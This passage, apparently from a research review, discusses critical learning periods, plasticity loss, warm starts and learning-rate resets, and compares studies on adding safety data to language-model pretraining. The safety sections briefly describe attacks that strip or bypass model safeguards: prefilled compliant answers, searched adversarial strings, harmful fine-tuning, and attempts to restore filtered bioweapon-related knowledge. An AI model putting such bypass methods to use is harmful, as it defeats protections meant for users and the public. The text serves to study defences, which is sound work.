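A block this long leaves a large mark even with one layer. The effect of depth is clearer after a short block that ends when the first pathway has only doubled, from 0.01 to 0.02. For three or more layers, the calculation uses a result derived by Shi and colleagues, that the difference between $a^{2/D-1}$ and $b^{2/D-1}$ stays constant while both pathways learn.

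| Layers in each pathway | Final strength of the second pathway, no block | Block until the first reaches 0.02 | Block until the first reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.010 |

The short block hardly matters in a network with one layer, but with four layers the second pathway loses most of its share. Kleinman and colleagues found the same trend when they blocked a pathway for a fixed number of epochs in networks of different depths. The exact figures depend on the layers starting out equal. In some of their runs, one layer started near 1 and the other near zero. With that start, the long block leaves the second pathway of a two-layer network at about 0.039.

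In every case in the table the two strengths add up to 1, so the fit is perfect. A permanent difference inside a network therefore need not affect its accuracy. If something later damaged the first pathway, however, a network with an even split would keep half the feature, while a network trained with the long block would lose nearly all of it. Similarly, in the two-source image experiments, early deficits changed the units' preferences much more than the final accuracy. Accuracy averaged over many classes can also hide errors. When Pawlak corrupted early pictures of only some classes, the trained networks often mistook pictures of other classes for those, even where overall accuracy stayed high. Safety data could likewise change how a model reaches its answers without changing its score on a standard test, although none of these experiments involved language.

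The same equations explain why late blocks have little effect. In a simulation with four layers per pathway, Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for 150 epochs, starting at one of three times. When the block came at the start, the open pathway alone learned every feature. A block from epoch 400 affected only the four weakest features, which the network had not yet learned, and a block from epoch 750 had almost no effect. Each feature has its own sensitive period, which ends when the network has learned it. The learning rate was constant, so a falling rate cannot explain the result.

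Kleinman and colleagues also tested whether the blocked pathway had lost the ability to learn. While they blocked it for the first 200 epochs, they permanently removed one feature from the open pathway. After the block ended, the blocked pathway learned only that feature. It could still learn, but the open pathway had left no error to learn from on the other features. The experiment copied one that the anatomist Ray Guillery did on kittens. In his experiment, the closed eye later improved only where damage to the open eye's retina had removed the competition.

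### Large steps can undo the imbalance

The equations above assume very small training steps. Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that the outcome changes when the steps are large and the pathways have more than two layers. In that case, a solution in which one pathway carries everything has higher curvature than a balanced one. If the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, the network cannot settle there. It overshoots repeatedly, and these oscillations gradually move strength to the weaker pathway.

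For two three-layer pathways and a target of 1, the one-sided solution has a curvature of 3, so it becomes unstable at learning rates above 0.67. At about 0.84, only an even split is stable. With two layers, every split has the same curvature, so large steps do not favour balance and would not correct the 90 to 1 ratio in this way.

Kim and Lee produced the imbalance by starting one pathway slightly stronger rather than by blocking the other, but the result was the same one-sided solution. They also saw the rebalancing in a small nonlinear network. Whether the imbalance is permanent in Kleinman and colleagues' model therefore depends on the learning rate.

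### Pretraining on one task, then another

The pathway model does not test performance on new data, so Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion for that. In this task, a network is given some entries of a table and must predict the rest, much as a film service predicts ratings from the few its viewers have given. The network was given 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in a 100-by-100 table. The missing entries can be predicted because a few independent patterns generate the whole table. The number of these patterns is the table's rank.

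When training starts from small random weights, depth greatly reduces error. On a table of rank 5, the average squared error was 0.795 with one layer, 0.053 with two and 0.0001 with three. This happens because, under the growth equation, strong features in a deep network grow quickly while weak ones barely grow. The network therefore tends to fit the visible entries with a few strong patterns, which is the right kind of solution for a low-rank table.

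Kleinman and colleagues then trained networks on a table of rank 10 before switching to the table of rank 5 for another 30,000 epochs. With three layers, a switch within the first 10,000 epochs did no harm. After a later switch, the network kept extra patterns from the old table and predicted the missing entries less well. Those patterns were strong by then, and the network could adjust them to fit the visible entries, so too little error remained for training to remove them. With one layer, pretraining made no difference because training changes only the visible entries and the network never learns to predict the rest.

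The damage also depended on the data. Pretraining on a table of rank 2 or rank 5 was harmless because it left no surplus patterns. Pretraining on a rank 10 table was also harmless if the network saw at least 3,000 entries of each table, because the new data then allowed only one good solution, which had exactly five patterns. Early data that was correct but incomplete could also do lasting harm, as it did in deeper networks trained first on 1,000 of the 1,500 available entries of the right table.

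By analogy, early data should matter most for behaviour that later training specifies only loosely. If post-training shows a model how to refuse a limited range of requests, many solutions could fit those examples, and pretraining might determine which one the model adopts and so how it responds to unfamiliar requests. That would be a reason to include safety data early, but broader safety data later on might be a cheaper remedy.

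These transfer experiments do not show that the start of training is special, because Kleinman and colleagues varied how long the first task lasted but not when it occurred. Training on the rank-10 table in the middle of the run might have left the same surplus patterns. The result is therefore better evidence for primacy bias than for a critical period. The pathway experiment, by contrast, did compare early, middle and late deficits.

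### What a linear model leaves out

A linear network cannot build complex features out of simpler ones, as an image classifier does when it combines edges into shapes. It therefore cannot directly represent what seems to go wrong after early training on blurred images, which is that the lower layers lack filters for fine detail. The competition account has a further problem with blur because it relies on the favoured pathway using up the error, but Achille and colleagues found that gradients in the first layers were no smaller after training on blurred images. The account fits the two-source experiments better because the sources in those experiments compete to predict the same labels.

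The solvable equations also depend on conditions including squared error, uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the features separate. Kleinman and colleagues tested the pathway result in three-layer networks with two common nonlinear functions and got nearly the same pattern. With one of these functions, a block in the middle of training slightly affected features the network had already partly learned, which did not happen in the linear case.

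In *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) trained a nonlinear network with one hidden layer on a slightly wrong version of a task for a million steps, then on the correct version for four million more. It stalled at a higher error than a network trained only on the correct version for four million steps. They attribute this to a severe slowdown, so more training might still close the gap, in which case the effect would be a loss of plasticity.

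In another experiment, they froze some of the hidden units early in training. If the freeze lasted long enough, those units stayed inactive after it ended, unless the labels contained enough random noise. This fits the linear account, since noise leaves an error that the other units cannot remove. These are preliminary results from a small model, but they suggest that early training can have lasting effects for reasons other than depth.

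## The view that training settings cause the damage and can undo it

Achille and colleagues called the damage from early training on blurred pictures permanent, but they tried only one remedy, which was more training on sharp pictures at a falling or low learning rate. The damage may be irreversible only under that schedule. On this view, early data leaves a network in a state that small updates cannot change, and a developer can repair the network by making the updates larger or by loosening the old weights before new data arrives. Much of the evidence comes from a problem in which nothing is wrong with the early data.

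### The warm-start penalty

Many organisations collect training data gradually, and retraining a network from scratch whenever more arrives is expensive. A warm start avoids this by continuing from the weights learned on the older data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images for 350 epochs, then on all of them for another 350. They trained a second network on all the images from random weights. Both learned to classify every training image correctly, but the warm-started network did worse on new images.

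The penalty varied with the network and the dataset. The table shows percent accuracy on unseen pictures, first for networks trained from scratch and then for networks trained after a warm start. All the networks were trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each step to the typical size of recent gradients. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Three-layer network | Logistic regression |
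|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 / 74.4 | 39.4 / 36.1 | 33.8 / 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 / 35.0 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 10.2 / 9.9 |
| SVHN | 93.6 / 93.5 | 76.7 / 69.4 | 22.4 / 22.2 |

Logistic regression has no hidden layers and its loss has a single valley, so the starting weights make little difference to where training ends.

Both halves of the data came from the same source, so the first half could not mislead the network as blurred images do. In *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that the penalty appeared after only five to ten passes through the first half, before the network had learned every picture in it. Phasing in the rest of the data gradually did not remove the penalty, and splitting the data into more stages made it worse. The penalty also appeared in very deep and wide networks.

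Ash and Adams used unusual training settings, though, with the learning rate held at 0.001 and no data augmentation. Even when trained from scratch, their ResNet-18 got 22 percent of new CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, while the one that Golatkar and colleagues trained with more ordinary settings got about 5 percent wrong. Some of the penalty may come from Ash and Adams's settings.

### Shrinking the old weights

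Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb. Before training continues on the larger dataset, it multiplies every weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise $p$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ with no noise gives a plain warm start, and $\lambda = 0$ gives a fresh random start. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) uses a scaled-down set of new random weights as the noise, adding 0.4 times the old weights to 0.1 times the new ones.

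Shrinking a network's weights makes it less confident without changing its answers. In a three-layer network without bias terms or normalisation, built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero), multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. Suppose the correct class for a picture leads the only other class by 6 points, which gives it a probability of 99.8 percent. After shrinking, the lead is 1.3 points and the probability is 79 percent. The network still picks the same class, but its loss on the picture rises from 0.002 to 0.24, so the picture produces a useful gradient again.

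In a plain warm start, new pictures produce much larger gradients than familiar ones. Ash and Adams suspect that this imbalance causes the penalty and that shrinking the weights works by reducing it. When they gave a ResNet 1,000 more CIFAR-10 pictures at a time, shrinking the weights by a factor of 0.6 before each round matched the accuracy of restarting from scratch with much less training, which suggests that the network kept something useful from the earlier rounds. Shrinking only the last layer didn't solve the problem, and neither did adding a lot of noise without shrinking.

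### Restoring the learning rate

Berariu and colleagues found that a learning rate ten times as high in the second phase removed much of the warm-start gap, though not all of it. They suggest that training normally begins with exploration, when large, noisy steps carry the network from one solution to another until it settles in a wide valley of the loss. A network already trained on similar pictures would explore less, because it ignores many irrelevant details and so has less noisy gradients. The result fits this hypothesis, but they did not measure the noise directly.

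Pawlak tested whether resetting the learning rate could undo the damage from blur and from warm starts. A ResNet-18 trained first on either blurred pictures or only 1,000 sharp ones, 2 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, and then for 160 epochs on the full set of sharp pictures. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3 percent per epoch. Both kinds of initial training lowered the final accuracy, and the small sharp set did more harm than the blur. Resetting the rate to 0.1 at the switch to the full set eliminated the accuracy gap from the warm start and most of the gap from the blur.

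This is a fairer test than the original blur experiment because the network trains on sharp pictures at the same learning rates as the control, and only the starting weights differ. Higher restart rates consistently gave better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs did more harm than continuing the original schedule, where the rate would have been about 0.054 or 0.030 respectively. Achille and colleagues' fixed-rate experiment also used 0.001.

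The small set of clear pictures did more harm than the blurred pictures, but the reset repaired all of that harm and only part of the harm from blur. The amount of harm is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to undo, possibly because even a few clear pictures require filters for fine detail, while heavily blurred ones do not.

The type of corruption may also affect how much a reset can repair, but Pawlak did not test resets when comparing other corruptions. At a fixed learning rate, networks that started on the mildest corruptions did slightly better than networks trained only on clean pictures, probably because the corruptions acted as data augmentation.

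### Fitting new data and generalising from it

A warm-started network can fit its new training pictures perfectly and still generalise badly to unseen ones. In other cases, a network can no longer fit the new training data. Researchers call both problems loss of plasticity, but a fix for one may not help with the other.

In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested a much harsher warm start. They first trained networks on a tenth of the data with half the labels randomised, then on the full dataset with correct labels. The networks still reached nearly perfect training accuracy. Four methods designed to keep networks able to fit new data made them fit it faster, but none improved accuracy on unseen pictures. Weight decay and data augmentation helped somewhat, and shrink and perturb was the most effective single method. Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate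 for each dataset, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to be the only reason the warm start lowered accuracy on unseen pictures.

In language-model pretraining, the two problems are harder to separate. A model that sees each text once has no fixed set of examples to memorise, so its loss on the next batch already measures how well it predicts unseen text. The distinction matters again in fine-tuning, where a model can memorise a small set of examples. But when Ash and Adams moved networks from one image dataset to another, a warm start from the old weights often helped if the second dataset was small. Starting from scratch tended to work better only when new data was plentiful.

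### Why networks stop learning

The most severe losses of plasticity occur after long sequences of changing tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of tasks in turn, each to tell two kinds of object apart. The network classified up to 88 percent of test pictures correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network at every learning rate shown.

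They looked for causes in a similar sequence of 800 tasks with handwritten digits, where each task rearranged the pixels differently. Three things changed as performance fell:

- Up to a quarter of the units went silent. A silent ReLU outputs zero for every input, so no gradient passes through it and its incoming weights stop changing.
- The weights kept growing, which can make the loss very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and so slow down learning.
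- The units became more alike, leaving fewer distinct features for the next task to build on.

None of these explains every case. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) found plasticity loss in networks with leaky ReLUs, which never go fully silent. In networks with another type of unit, the features became less varied but plasticity did not decline. They propose that plasticity declines because the loss surface comes to curve in fewer independent directions at the start of each new task, leaving the network fewer ways to learn. This change coincided with plasticity loss in all their experiments, but that is only a correlation. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) also reports largely negative results for weight size, feature variety and silent units as causes, and emphasises the shape of the loss surface.

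In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) conclude that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so fixing one can leave the others in place. Their best general remedy combined weight decay with layer normalisation, which gives the signals entering a layer's units a fixed average and spread. Networks trained with both tended to gain accuracy over 20 successive tasks instead of losing it. They also note that a network may lose plasticity and later recover it.

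Batch size may also matter. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) analyses a network with two ReLU units that become nearly identical during pretraining. They can separate again only by learning from inputs that activate one unit and not the other. If the angle between their weights is 0.01 radians, such inputs make up about 0.3 percent of the total, and only about a third of batches of 128 contain one. The units may therefore take much longer to separate than a calculation over all possible inputs predicts.

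It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, which go through only a few training stages. Dohare and colleagues say plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. Tests on language models are needed to show whether a single long stage has a similar effect.

### The effective learning rate

Weight growth matters for this view because it can make a network's updates less effective even when the learning rate stays constant. This happens in networks with normalisation layers. Because these layers rescale the signals, doubling all the weights that feed into one leaves the output unchanged, and only the direction of the weight vector matters. Turning a long vector through a given angle takes a larger step than turning a short one. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, express this as an effective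 learning rate:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} \;\text{ for plain gradient descent}, \qquad \eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \;\text{ for Adam and similar optimizers}$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. If it is 1, the gradient also has length 1 and is at right angles to the weights, and the learning rate is 0.1, then one step of gradient descent turns the weights by about 5.7 degrees. If the weights have grown to length 2, the gradient is half as long, so the step is 0.05 and turns them by 1.4 degrees, a quarter as much. Adam's steps stay about the same length whatever the size of the gradient, so a step of 0.1 turns the longer weights by 2.9 degrees, half as much as before they grew.

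Lyle and colleagues tested this effect by training a small image network on random labels, which they replaced with new random ones 500 times. With layer normalisation, the weights grew and the network did worse on later sets of labels. When they scaled the weights back to their original length after each set, the network kept learning as well as a new one. Scaling the weights does not change this network's outputs, so it erased nothing the network had learned. The task is artificial, but this is good evidence that weight growth alone can cause a loss of plasticity and that the loss is reversible.

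The same idea helps with warm starts. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2025) scaled each layer's weights slightly towards their original size after every update. On warm starts from half the data, this matched or beat the other methods they tested, in both small and large networks.

Achille and colleagues and Kleinman and colleagues kept the learning rate $\eta$ constant in some runs to rule out a falling rate as the cause of critical periods. In a network with normalisation layers, however, the effective learning rate would still have fallen if the weights grew.

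### Re-warming and delayed generalisation

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) proposes "re-warming", or raising the effective learning rate. After every update, the method scales each layer's weights back to their original length so the effective rate follows the schedule the developer sets. It then raises the learning rate, either at regular intervals or when a jump in the loss suggests the data has changed, and lets it fall again.

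Lyle and colleagues tested this on warm-started image networks, which trained for 70 epochs on 10, 50 or 100 percent of CIFAR-10 and then for another 70 on all of it. With re-warming, the networks reached the same final accuracy whatever the size of the first dataset. Raising the learning rate without controlling the weights' length worked less well. The updates were similar in size but changed the networks' internal features less in the second phase. A learning rate schedule of five cycles also closed the accuracy gap when the new data arrived halfway through the third cycle, so the rate did not have to rise at the moment the data arrived.

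In some runs where different layers had different learning rates, restoring the rate from the first phase did not completely close the gap. Closing it required a higher rate, and the smallest gaps came from a rate ten times as high as in the first phase.

The paper links these results to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117. It saw a fifth of the possible sums and typically memorised them within about a thousand steps, but at a low learning rate it kept failing on the rest. Even after several hundred thousand steps at the low rate, raising it to 0.01 made the network generalise, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

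One conjecture is that grokking and the warm-start penalty have the same cause: the network's existing features fit the training data well enough that small updates never replace them. Those features come from random starting weights in grokking and from earlier data in a warm start. The same remedy works for both, which supports the conjecture without proving it. However, a high learning rate was not enough for one version of the transformer with layer normalisation, which generalised only when weight decay also reduced the normalisation layers' scaling factors. Changing the features is therefore not enough if the network cannot reach better ones.

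### What a higher learning rate costs

The claim that training settings can undo early damage is trivially true in the extreme case, because a large enough learning rate would scramble the weights, which amounts to starting again. The claim is useful only if the repair takes less compute than retraining and preserves what the network should keep.

The evidence for a higher learning rate is mixed. Ash and Adams searched over batch sizes and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, and found some warm-started networks that did as well as new ones. But those networks took about as long to train as new ones, and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights, as if they had forgotten the first phase. Lyle and colleagues found that repeatedly raising the rate made reinforcement learning unstable in some Atari games. Results improved when they stopped the cycles partway and continued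 at a low rate. Shrink and perturb preserves more of what the network learned earlier, but Lee and colleagues warn that any reset can destroy knowledge that a developer no longer has the data to restore.

A reset does not close every gap, either. Some blur damage remained in Pawlak's experiment, and Dohare and colleagues found another gap when they taught a network the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. They returned the learning rate to 0.1 for each new group and used weight decay and batch normalisation. The network at first did better than one retrained from scratch, but it fell behind after 40 classes and ended 5 percent less accurate. Continually re-randomising a tiny share of the least-used units prevented the drop in accuracy, which suggests that the cause lay in the units, not the learning rate.

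A defender of the learning-rate explanation could reply that the reset was too small, since Lyle and colleagues sometimes needed a rate higher than the original. But if every failure can be explained by saying the rate was too low, no experiment could count against the explanation. A fair test would specify in advance how much training is allowed for recovery and how much earlier knowledge the network must keep.

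Recovering the original accuracy also does not prove that the network has fully recovered. Looking only at accuracy can miss the confusions that Pawlak found after corrupting only some classes. These confusions did not occur among the always-clean classes, even when half the classes had begun with corrupted pictures. Pawlak concludes that such errors respond less to a learning-rate reset, but gives no figures for the comparison. Looking only at accuracy can also miss the one-sided units in Kleinman and colleagues' two-source networks.

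If a high learning rate can overwrite harmful early learning, it can presumably overwrite useful early learning too. The effects of safety data at the start of pretraining would then have to last through most of a run at or near the peak rate. If safety data were added as the rate falls, the updates that followed would be much smaller, unless a later stage raised the rate again.

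## The view that safety data belongs in pretraining from the start

One reason to include safety data from the first step of pretraining is that safety training added only at the end is brittle. Critics argue that this late training changes how a model behaves without removing what it has learned, so a clever prompt or further training can bring the unsafe behaviour back. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining* that "alignment is not unlearning". They conclude that a model should learn safe behaviour along with everything else, and they compare this to children first meeting difficult subjects in supervised settings.

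Safety data spread through pretraining could have lasting effects because there is so much of it, even if the first tokens matter no more than later ones. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a critical period, although the comparison with children suggests one. Most of the studies that support this view can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of using more data.

### Feedback on every sentence

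Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of the idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, and tried to stop them producing offensive text, personal information or badly formatted code. Their best method overall was conditional training, in which an automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code and a marker in front labels it good or bad. The model learns from both kinds and associates each with its marker, so the user starts the model with the "good" marker to get acceptable text. This cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Discarding bad documents also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

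Korbak and colleagues also tested starting the feedback later, by taking ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 percent of training, resetting the learning-rate schedule and applying the feedback to the rest. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the last half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth (lower is better). The models with feedback throughout also resisted hostile prompts better. But the models that started later received only a half and a tenth as much feedback, and Korbak and colleagues link the result to the amount of feedback. The experiment therefore can't show that early feedback was more effective per token.

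### The Safety Pretraining recipe

Maini and colleagues applied the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. Instead of only labelling harmful text, they rewrote much of it.

1. Two classifiers rate each web document for harm from 0 to 5, and the higher rating counts. Documents rated 0 stay as they are.
2. A language model rewrites documents rated 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The rewritten corpus contains about 100 billion tokens.
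3. Documents rated 4 or 5 become dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. The language model then turns these dialogues into articles that teach the same moral lesson.
4. In passages flagged as unsafe, the researchers insert a special warning token at random positions, amounting to 5 percent of the passage's length. The token never appears in safe text, so the model learns to expect it only near harmful content.

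The warning token also helps steer the finished model. Ordinary beam search builds an answer by keeping several candidate continuations and repeatedly extending the most likely ones. Maini and colleagues' version, Safe Beam Search, first checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token right after each candidate. It discards the half with the highest warning probabilities, then keeps the most likely of the rest.

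Suppose four candidates have likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and warning probabilities of 0.20, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02. The search discards the first and third, even though the first is the most likely, and the second becomes the leading candidate. Because the cut is relative, the search keeps half the candidates even if all of them are harmful.

Other researchers add different material to pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, uses synthetic documents about how AI systems behave.

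### Results before and after benign fine-tuning

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Maini and colleagues first tested the base models by turning the requests into unfinished texts for the models to complete. The rate was 44 percent after standard pretraining and 11 percent after safety pretraining. After instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, the rate fell to nearly zero for every model, so testing only at this stage would have shown no benefit from safety pretraining.

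The difference reappeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows how the result changed as Maini and colleagues added each kind of data.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after benign fine-tuning | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
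| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus warning tokens | about 8% | – |

This is good evidence that pretraining data can affect how well later safety training survives. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the control models never saw the rewritten documents, refusals or lessons at any stage of pretraining.

Maini and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 8 percent when warning tokens are introduced in pretraining and about 30 percent when they are introduced only in instruction tuning. But they say the second model had "standard pretraining", which seems to mean unfiltered web text. If so, it also lacked the other safety data, which had already brought the rate down to 20 percent without any warning tokens. The tokens themselves would then have lowered the rate by about 12 percentage points when added in pretraining and about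 9 when added in instruction tuning. The first drop is larger in proportion, but the two differ by only about 3 points, compared with about 22 between the reported rates.

Later tests were also less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined variants of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones.

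### Safety judgements between sentences

Warning tokens at random positions can appear before the harmful content they are meant to flag. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the tokens much less effective without the special search. Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, puts each safety judgement after the text it concerns. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe, with the type of harm. The training text ends after an unsafe label. The model therefore learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it judges the text unsafe. This requires no change to the way it generates text. Post-training uses the same format.

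They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model resisted attacks better than both a standard model and the one from Maini and colleagues. In one attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In another, a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

The more informative comparison is with a model that learned the same habit only in post-training. That model caught 80 percent of unsafe responses, while the model that had also practised in pretraining caught 91 percent, with slightly more false alarms. Both remained robust after benign fine-tuning. Pretraining helped when an attacker fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, which quickly erased the habit in the model that had learned it only in post-training. The benign fine-tuning result counts against the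 view that late safety training is always shallow, because at least one kind of late training survived the test that Maini and colleagues used.

However, Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that the developer controls the fine-tuning service, so for both models they mixed in a few of the original post-training examples (around 30) and prompted the model to begin each answer with a safety judgement. Without these two measures, attack success against their model was about 21 percent instead of 0 after benign fine-tuning, and about 80 percent instead of 7 after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave both measures out, so safety judgements in pretraining did not protect the model against a determined user.

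### Reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

Developers could also move part of post-training earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning works on a model that has barely begun pretraining. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained copies of these checkpoints on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers.

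After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It also left scores on six general benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

Results from the earliest checkpoints varied with the random seed. A blog post about the study, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the researchers trained each early checkpoint with four seeds and reported the best result, because some seeds brought no improvement. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning helped but fell short of supervised fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining closed that gap. Using a model four times as large did not make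 reinforcement learning more effective.

The study makes early reinforcement learning look feasible, but it did not test safety, and a refusal is harder to check automatically than a sum. Training on each copy also stopped after reinforcement learning instead of returning to pretraining, so we don't know whether the new skill would have survived the remaining tens of billions of tokens. Checkpoints that did better before reinforcement learning generally did better after it too, which is a reason to start reinforcement learning later.

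### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use data compression to try to explain why safety training might be shallow. A model that gives the next token a probability $p$ can encode that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. To save the most space overall, it should favour the largest dataset, where even small savings per token add up.

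Ji and colleagues consider a model fitted to a large pretraining dataset and a much smaller alignment dataset. They then add a third dataset that is smaller still, which represents later fine-tuning. Under their assumptions, the fit to each of the first two datasets gets worse in inverse proportion to its size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{pre}} \;\approx\; |\mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{align}}$$

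Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is the increase in the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset. The relation holds only up to a constant factor. With a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. They use the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour.

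In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which suggests that it is easier to move a model back towards its pretrained state than away from it. However, some of the differences were tiny, and the loss could also have been lower because the earlier versions' answers were more predictable.

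In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models, and in copies of a small model, TinyLlama, that had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion.

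The TinyLlama result suggests that safety training wears off faster if it comes after more pretraining. It does not show what would happen to safety data included in pretraining, and Ji and colleagues say they could not afford to test elasticity throughout training.

Their theory doesn't account for the order of training either. It describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, so only the size of each dataset matters. Ten billion tokens of safety data would be equally durable at the start of pretraining, at the end or afterwards. Elasticity is therefore a reason to use more safety data, which pretraining has room for, but not to prefer the first trillion tokens to the last. The theory is also clearly incomplete on this point. A few thousand fine-tuning examples changed the behaviour of the models in Ji and colleagues' own experiments, but they would hardly affect a model pretrained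 on trillions of tokens if only size mattered.

### Whether to remove harmful text altogether

People who want safety built into pretraining disagree about what to do with harmful text. Deleting it is the simplest option, but a model that has never seen abuse may not recognise it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing about the most toxic 9 percent of one corpus lowered a model's score for producing toxic text by 18 percent and its score for identifying toxic text by 1 percent. Maini and colleagues' model trained only on documents rated 0 was less safe after fine-tuning than the one trained on unfiltered text, which also suggests that deletion can be counterproductive.

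The strongest evidence for deletion comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of pretraining. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

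O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by post-training methods could withstand. Benign fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a large amount for a capable attacker, but collecting good material on a dangerous subject could be expensive.

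Filtering did not help when the prompt included a passage with the answer, which the filtered models could use as well as any other model. Adding false biology documents to the last 50 billion tokens of training brought no convincing further benefit.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal signals away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

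| Correction applied | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
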